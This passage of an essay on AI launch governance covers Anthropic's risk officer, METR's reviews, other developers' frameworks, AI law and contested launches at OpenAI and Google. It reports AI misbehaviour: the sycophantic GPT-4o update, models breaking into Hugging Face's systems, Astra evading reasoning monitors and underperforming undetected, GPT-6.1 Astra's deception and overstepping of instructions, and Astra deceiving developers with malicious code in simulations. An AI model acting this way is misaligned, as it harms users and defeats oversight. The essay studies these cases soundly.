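The RSO's jobs of enforcing the policy and proposing changes to it can also conflict. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests were worse. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic still relaxed a limit soon after breaching it.

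### A founder as risk officer

Both publicly known holders of the post co-founded Anthropic. AI Productivity reported that in October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the RSO, so it doesn't confirm that Kaplan still holds the post.

A co-founder who runs research has advantages in this role. He can read the test results himself and hears about a model months before launch, so he is less likely to rubber-stamp someone else's summary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has real authority. He is also hard to dismiss. If he resigned over a launch, employees and investors would want to know why, which may protect him better than a policy clause would protect an unknown compliance manager.

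The problem with this arrangement is the officer's lack of independence. A co-founder normally owns a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer helped create the models he is judging. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, a bank's risk officer could not hold such a job. Two founders may also share the same blind spots after years of working together, which would make the second approval a weaker check.

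An outsider with no research duties would have the opposite weaknesses. He might depend on the research teams for every figure and learn of problems late. Anthropic could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping a senior scientist as RSO and giving a separate safety reviewer direct access to the LTBT, but its published policy does not provide for such a reviewer.

### When the board and the trust must agree

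The policy's clearest case of joint consent involves the board and the LTBT. Suppose Anthropic concludes that its new model would be dangerous, but that releasing it would add little risk because two rivals already sell similar models. Anthropic calls this reasoning a "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, and either can withhold approval by refusing or by doing nothing.

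It makes sense to require more approvals here, because any company can argue that a rival would cause the harm anyway, and that argument always favours launching. But the policy doesn't name the person who decides whether the comparison played a "major" role. It separately requires extra analysis when the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies even "partly" on such a comparison, so a report could include that analysis without triggering the vote. The vote is on the report, and the policy doesn't explain how it applies to a model that Anthropic launches between reports.

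The LTBT gained other powers in April 2026. It can request an external review of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These powers give the trustees evidence not selected by the chief executive. None of them lets the LTBT stop an ordinary launch, although it has slower and less direct influence through its power to select directors.

### What staff can do

Anthropic must give the final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, the company had to give that version to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted one. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Even 200 readers make it difficult for two executives to hide a weak assessment, though the readers see the final version only after the executives approve it.

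Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or not, to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to him. If the complaint is about the RSO, they must also be able to report it to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation, gives the board quarterly updates, and tells it promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 it published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

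This procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so staff could not use it to report a reckless launch if the chief executive and the RSO had followed every step in approving it. The procedure could matter a great deal if the chief executive launched a model without the RSO's approval, because someone would then have to decide whether the policy requires both to approve. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and it might consider the same question.

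### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

Outside reviewers usually test the evidence behind a decision after executives have made it. Under the policy, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later require this.

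The evaluation group METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic published in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of the February report's section on automated research, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of misalignment, meaning that models might pursue harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the RSO could not have objected to earlier because Anthropic had not noticed it.

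Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that misalignment rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

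METR accepted the conclusion that the two executives had approved, but it did so because of the model's limited capability, a reason that will stop applying as models improve. A board should read this kind of criticism before a launch, when it can still ask what will replace limited capability as the main protection.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. Still, a review that the company can suppress is a weak check, however well the company behaves. For a later review of the section on automated research, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so, which is a real improvement.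 Anthropic's chief executive also reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that evaluators with access similar to employees' have begun working inside the company.

The later review was about a threshold that matters for several of the policy's rules. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if, among other things, AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

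*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear which rules now apply. External review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses this threshold) and the report has significant redactions. If only the company's expected progress has crossed the threshold, Anthropic might not yet have such a model. The RSO interprets the policy, so he probably decides whether it does, and that decision affects how much outside scrutiny his other decisions get.

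Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, but his announcement is not evidence that the RSO had refused anything.

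### Five other developers

The table compares section 3.4 with the frameworks that five other developers published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so some details may have changed.

| Developer and framework | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can stop a launch | Who can override | When the board learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
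| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and RSO | Probably either of them; the board or LTBT if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | Not stated | Promptly after approval |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal teams | An internal governance body | That body, by not accepting the safety case | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal teams | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Those executives | Not stated | General board oversight, with no timing stated |
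| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon, February 2025 | An evaluation team | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the five frameworks gives a named risk officer a veto separate from the power to approve a launch. At Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the same executives can approve or refuse a launch, so there is no separate formal objection for anyone to override. Microsoft comes closest to separating risk from sales, because its decision-makers are in charge of AI governance. But they may delegate the decision, and the framework doesn't restrict whom they choose.

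When a model crosses a dangerous threshold, Amazon sends the results to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. This makes it harder for the senior vice president to withhold bad results. However, the framework doesn't give the security officer a separate vote, and its term "senior leadership" could mean almost any group of executives.

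Google DeepMind's rule has the most useful default of the five. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company may not make it generally available until the governance body has found the safety case adequate, so the launch is delayed if the body doesn't reach a decision. The body's independence depends on who sits on it.

xAI's framework is the vaguest about people and the most specific about numbers. One condition for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. Such a limit would suit a veto, but the framework doesn't name anyone who must hold the model back if it fails.

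Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Such promises bind the company, but they don't give a risk officer a veto, because the executives who want to launch may also be the ones who decide whether the mitigation is sufficient.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on responsibility. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

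That chapter divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. A company can comply by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body, ownership of the risks to the executives who run research and products, and support and monitoring to an executive such as a chief risk officer. That executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works.

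A chief science officer who is also the RSO would not fit that description. Anthropic could still comply with the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else or by making another suitable arrangement, which the Code accepts. But the Code evidently favors keeping the job of judging the risks separate from the job of building the models.

The Code also forbids signatories from proceeding with a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable. It doesn't require them to give any individual the power to stop a launch, so a company could let its chief executive decide whether the risks are acceptable.

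California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't specify who should decide on deployment, but it can make a company's own choice enforceable. If the framework requires a risk officer's approval, launching without that approval could break the law, much as the FAA treated SpaceX's promised readiness poll as binding.

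Anthropic keeps its compliance documents for laws such as SB 53 separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so the requirement for the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is clearly enforceable under those laws only if the compliance documents also include it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for telling a superior or the authorities that they have reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In effect, this gives them a legally protected right to escalate, which partly fills the gap in the RSO's job security but doesn't delay a launch or require anyone to answer the objection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

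New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than California's law. It required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither the original bill nor the amended law gives a risk officer a veto. The original ban would have given the officer a strong argument against a dangerous launch, but the developer would still have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

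### Expert opinion and ratings

Experts broadly favour having risk officers at AI developers, but surveys have not established how much power experts think these officers should have. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues published a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. They invited 92 people, and 51 responded. The survey covered 50 safety practices, including having a chief risk officer. On average, respondents agreed with all 50.

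That is weak support for any one practice, because people who agree with everything on a list haven't had to choose between the items. A chief risk officer who could only advise would have satisfied the statement as well as one with a veto. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and the people most worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

Ratings of the companies are less favorable. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company had an executive risk officer. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies more broadly in December 2025 and gave none an overall grade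 above C+.

Both ratings depend heavily on published documents. A company with a powerful but unpublicised risk officer would score badly, while a company whose framework gives the officer an impressive title might score well even if the chief executive ignored that officer. The ratings are better evidence of how little developers have publicly promised than of who prevails in disputes over a launch.

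## AI launches in which an objection was tested

Published frameworks describe who should prevail when staff object to a launch, but evidence of how AI developers have resolved such objections comes from a handful of cases since 2022, most of them at OpenAI. The evidence includes sworn testimony, press reports that rely on insiders, and the companies' own statements, which are not equally reliable.

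### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The companies said that each needed the board's approval to release a model above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. On paper, this requirement for joint consent was a much stronger check than the advice that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives the chief executive today.

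In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. By his account, the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. His account was second-hand. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 without prior approval.

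Nobody overruled the DSB. Microsoft ran Bing, so it could start the test without any action by the DSB, much as SpaceX could launch Starship SN8 after the FAA had refused.

OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed about the DSB's work. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Sam Altman told them in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who believe a safety committee has approved a product have no reason to step in. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

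### GPT-4 Turbo and the testimony of 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. One question that came up in court in 2026 was whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, had needed the DSB's review.

The most direct evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs a rival AI company, but *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him.

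Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had described the episode in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, but his account provides little corroboration. In a deposition in October 2025, he said the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

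The claim that the model had not had a safety review came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and he was responding to Molo's assumptions, so his answer is not evidence that they were true.

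KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute over one model's review. There is sworn testimony that Altman misreported the lawyers' view, but the claim that the model skipped its review rests only on an opposing lawyer's contention.

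If the testimony is right, Altman was trying to put the model outside the DSB's remit, as the head of lending did when he called a new loan service an improvement to an old one. That way, nobody would have to overrule a veto. The DSB would have been harder to avoid if it had itself decided which models needed its review, as the SAG now can in doubtful cases.

Testimony at the trial also described a board that could have stopped a launch but did not hear of it in time. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her evidence cautiously.

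### The risk evaluation of Bard

Google opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. The next month, The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had judged Bard not ready because it could make false and dangerous statements. They had the power to write a risk evaluation, and Jen Gennai, who led the team, changed it before it went further. According to the Times' unnamed sources, she removed the recommendation against launching and played down the risks.

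Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business then decided on a limited experimental launch, with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

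Both sides agree that she edited the evaluation but disagree about the direction of the edits. Publishing the two drafts would show which side is right. Her remark about the reviewers' role may matter more, because if it was correct, they could not even recommend against a launch. And if the senior leaders saw only her version, they did not reject the reviewers' objection, because it never reached them. Thiokol's objection was lost the same way before the Challenger launch. Google could easily have required that every reviewer's own text go to the decision-makers, with the manager's comments attached.

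### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. That May, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* how the update had passed its checks.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were mostly worried about its tone, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

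The numbers were less independent of the model's training than they looked, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A model that learns to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. The testers' vague unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

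OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as "blocking concerns". It would block a launch over them based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

The promise shifts the burden of proof, since testers no longer need quantitative evidence to be taken seriously. But OpenAI did not say who can block a launch. If the executive who weighs the testers' impressions also wants to launch, the testers still only advise. The account also comes only from OpenAI. It is believable because the company was admitting a mistake, but the company chose what to include and did not identify who made the decision.

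### Astra from August to September 2026

The Astra case began with test results, and no named person is known to have objected. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI halted some research at once and paused part of its training for two weeks while it secured its own systems. Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. An official told Axios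 that the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI volunteered the information (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

As of 18 August, many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned training run were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described a new power to stop work. If automated monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt is therefore enough to pause the work, though it does not stop a launch under the framework's Appendix B. The new rule covers training, testing and similar internal work, but not the decision to release a model.

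The large training run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. Only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was by then a few weeks late.

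OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and admitted a significant weakness. As one safeguard, OpenAI monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. OpenAI launched it anyway, partly because it broke security rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI gave reasons for accepting the residual risk but did not name anyone who had accepted it.

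OpenAI scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and the company confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially in work without human assistance. A tendency to exceed instructions is most dangerous in that kind of work.

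OpenAI cancelled only this version of GPT-6, and it plans to build later versions on the same base model.

### Who decided about Astra

Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have advised on GPT-6 Astra and the chief executive or his delegate should have decided, unless the board's Safety and Security Committee stepped in. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September attribute each judgement to "we" and mention none of the three.

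Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and the researcher Fouad Matin briefed reporters on the Critical designation. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Any of them may have shaped the outcome, but their public statements do not show that they made the decision.

At least three explanations of the September stop fit the public facts. Jain's team may have advised against the launch and persuaded Altman. The SSC may have used its power to halt a release. Or the model may have failed a fixed test that nobody tried to waive. OpenAI had introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before any internal use of Astra, and it had listed deception among its blocking concerns after the GPT-4o update. If the third explanation is correct, OpenAI would have applied the lessons of 2025 as intended, but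 it has not confirmed the connection.

### What a stop shows without a formal veto

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety advisers can win without a veto. It is weaker evidence that they could win against a chief executive who wanted to launch.

A single stopped launch is only weak evidence that a company's safety staff can block launches. In the earlier example of 100 launches, the risk officer's objections stopped 7 harmful launches under a veto and an average of 4.9 under an escalation right, so a stop is only about 1.4 times as likely under a veto. Someone who first thought it equally likely that the staff could block a launch or could only advise should, after seeing one stop, put the chance that they can block one at about 59%. The stop would be much stronger evidence if the chief executive had publicly promised the model for October, argued for launching it and lost.

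What a company loses by cancelling a launch also matters. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that OpenAI had to scrap the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before. A company whose only new model has failed its tests would face a harder choice.

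### Whether a private company should decide alone

Jackson, writing in the AI policy publication Transformer, thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He noted that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during internal work and had seemingly taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its AI agents had accessed government medical data. He also argued that any developer stands to make a great deal of money from having the best model on the market, and that a careful developer's rivals may not be careful. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

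The most obvious reply is that a company must be free not to sell its own product. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate this, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

This is right about stopping but doesn't address Jackson's main worry, because the dangerous decision is the one to release. Joint consent would satisfy both of them. The developer could withhold a model on its own but would need an outside body's agreement to launch one. Under such a rule, GPT-6.1 Astra would have stayed unreleased, and GPT-6 Astra would have needed a second approval.

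That approval might have made a difference. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and had sent them malicious code. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so the result may exaggerate what it would do in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model was not certain it was in a simulation and attacked even targets it had described as real. OpenAI had found no such behaviour in its own simulations. The institute can only advise by publishing its findings, and customers had already been using the model for 25 days when it did so.

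Other objections to an outside decision-maker are stronger. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing inside OpenAI, so a government that approved only public releases would not have been asked about that testing. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wants independent oversight and a way to find out how such decisions are made, but he also warned that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit. Even without capture, an outside body can have mixed loyalties, as with the FAA, which has a duty to promote the space industry it regulates. Requiring a second approval will also wrongly stop some safe models, including ones that would help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

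Competition may also be a less reliable pressure than Jackson supposed. When OpenAI paused its training in August, Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jackson expected that Anthropic might take advantage of a delay at OpenAI. Instead, Anthropic paused the general release of its own new advanced models on 30 November, as Eadicicco reported. Jackson's concern still has some force, though, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further, arguing that slowing down is not the point. Newman-Griffis wants enforceable, government-written limits, and complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes.

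### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Outsiders learn of an objection only if someone has a reason to reveal it.

| Case | What happened to the concern | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft ran the test without approval | A former employee spoke to a newspaper about a year and a half later |
| GPT-4 Turbo | In dispute | A memo to directors, press reports and a lawsuit |
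| Bard | The product launched | Insiders spoke to reporters |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI launched despite it | The company explained itself after users complained |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed the release, then launched | Company announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI stopped the release | A newspaper report, which the company confirmed |

The four older cases became public because an insider was unhappy, a competitor sued or the product failed in front of its users. None of these would normally expose a launch that a company had quietly blocked, because a blocked model has no users and the person who objected has no grievance. Concerns that led to a repair before the launch are even less likely to become public.

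Suppose AI developers stop 20 launches after objections and overrule another 20 objections. If the public learns of 5% of the stops and 30% of the overrulings, it will hear of one stop and six overrulings, and conclude that safety staff lose 86% of the time when they actually lose 50% of the time.

Selective disclosure can also make safety staff appear to lose less often than they do. By August 2026 the leading developers had signed a joint letter about pacing AI development, and a company could expect credit for holding a model back. If safety objections stopped 20 launches and were overruled in 20 others, and the public learned of half the stops and a tenth of the overrulings, it would hear of ten stops and two overrulings. Safety staff would then appear to lose 17% of the time, when the actual rate was 50%. The contrast between OpenAI's troubles in 2022 and 2023 and its restraint in 2026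 may therefore partly reflect a change in which decisions became public.

Lawsuits add their own bias, because lawyers choose the documents and questions that help their side. Musk's lawyers had reason to look for a model that skipped its review, but not for one that the DSB had rejected. OpenAI could have supplied examples of models the DSB had turned down, but confidentiality hides successful objections as well as overruled ones. Zico Kolter would not say whether the SSC had ever halted a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has used that power several times, never needed it, or never dared to use it.
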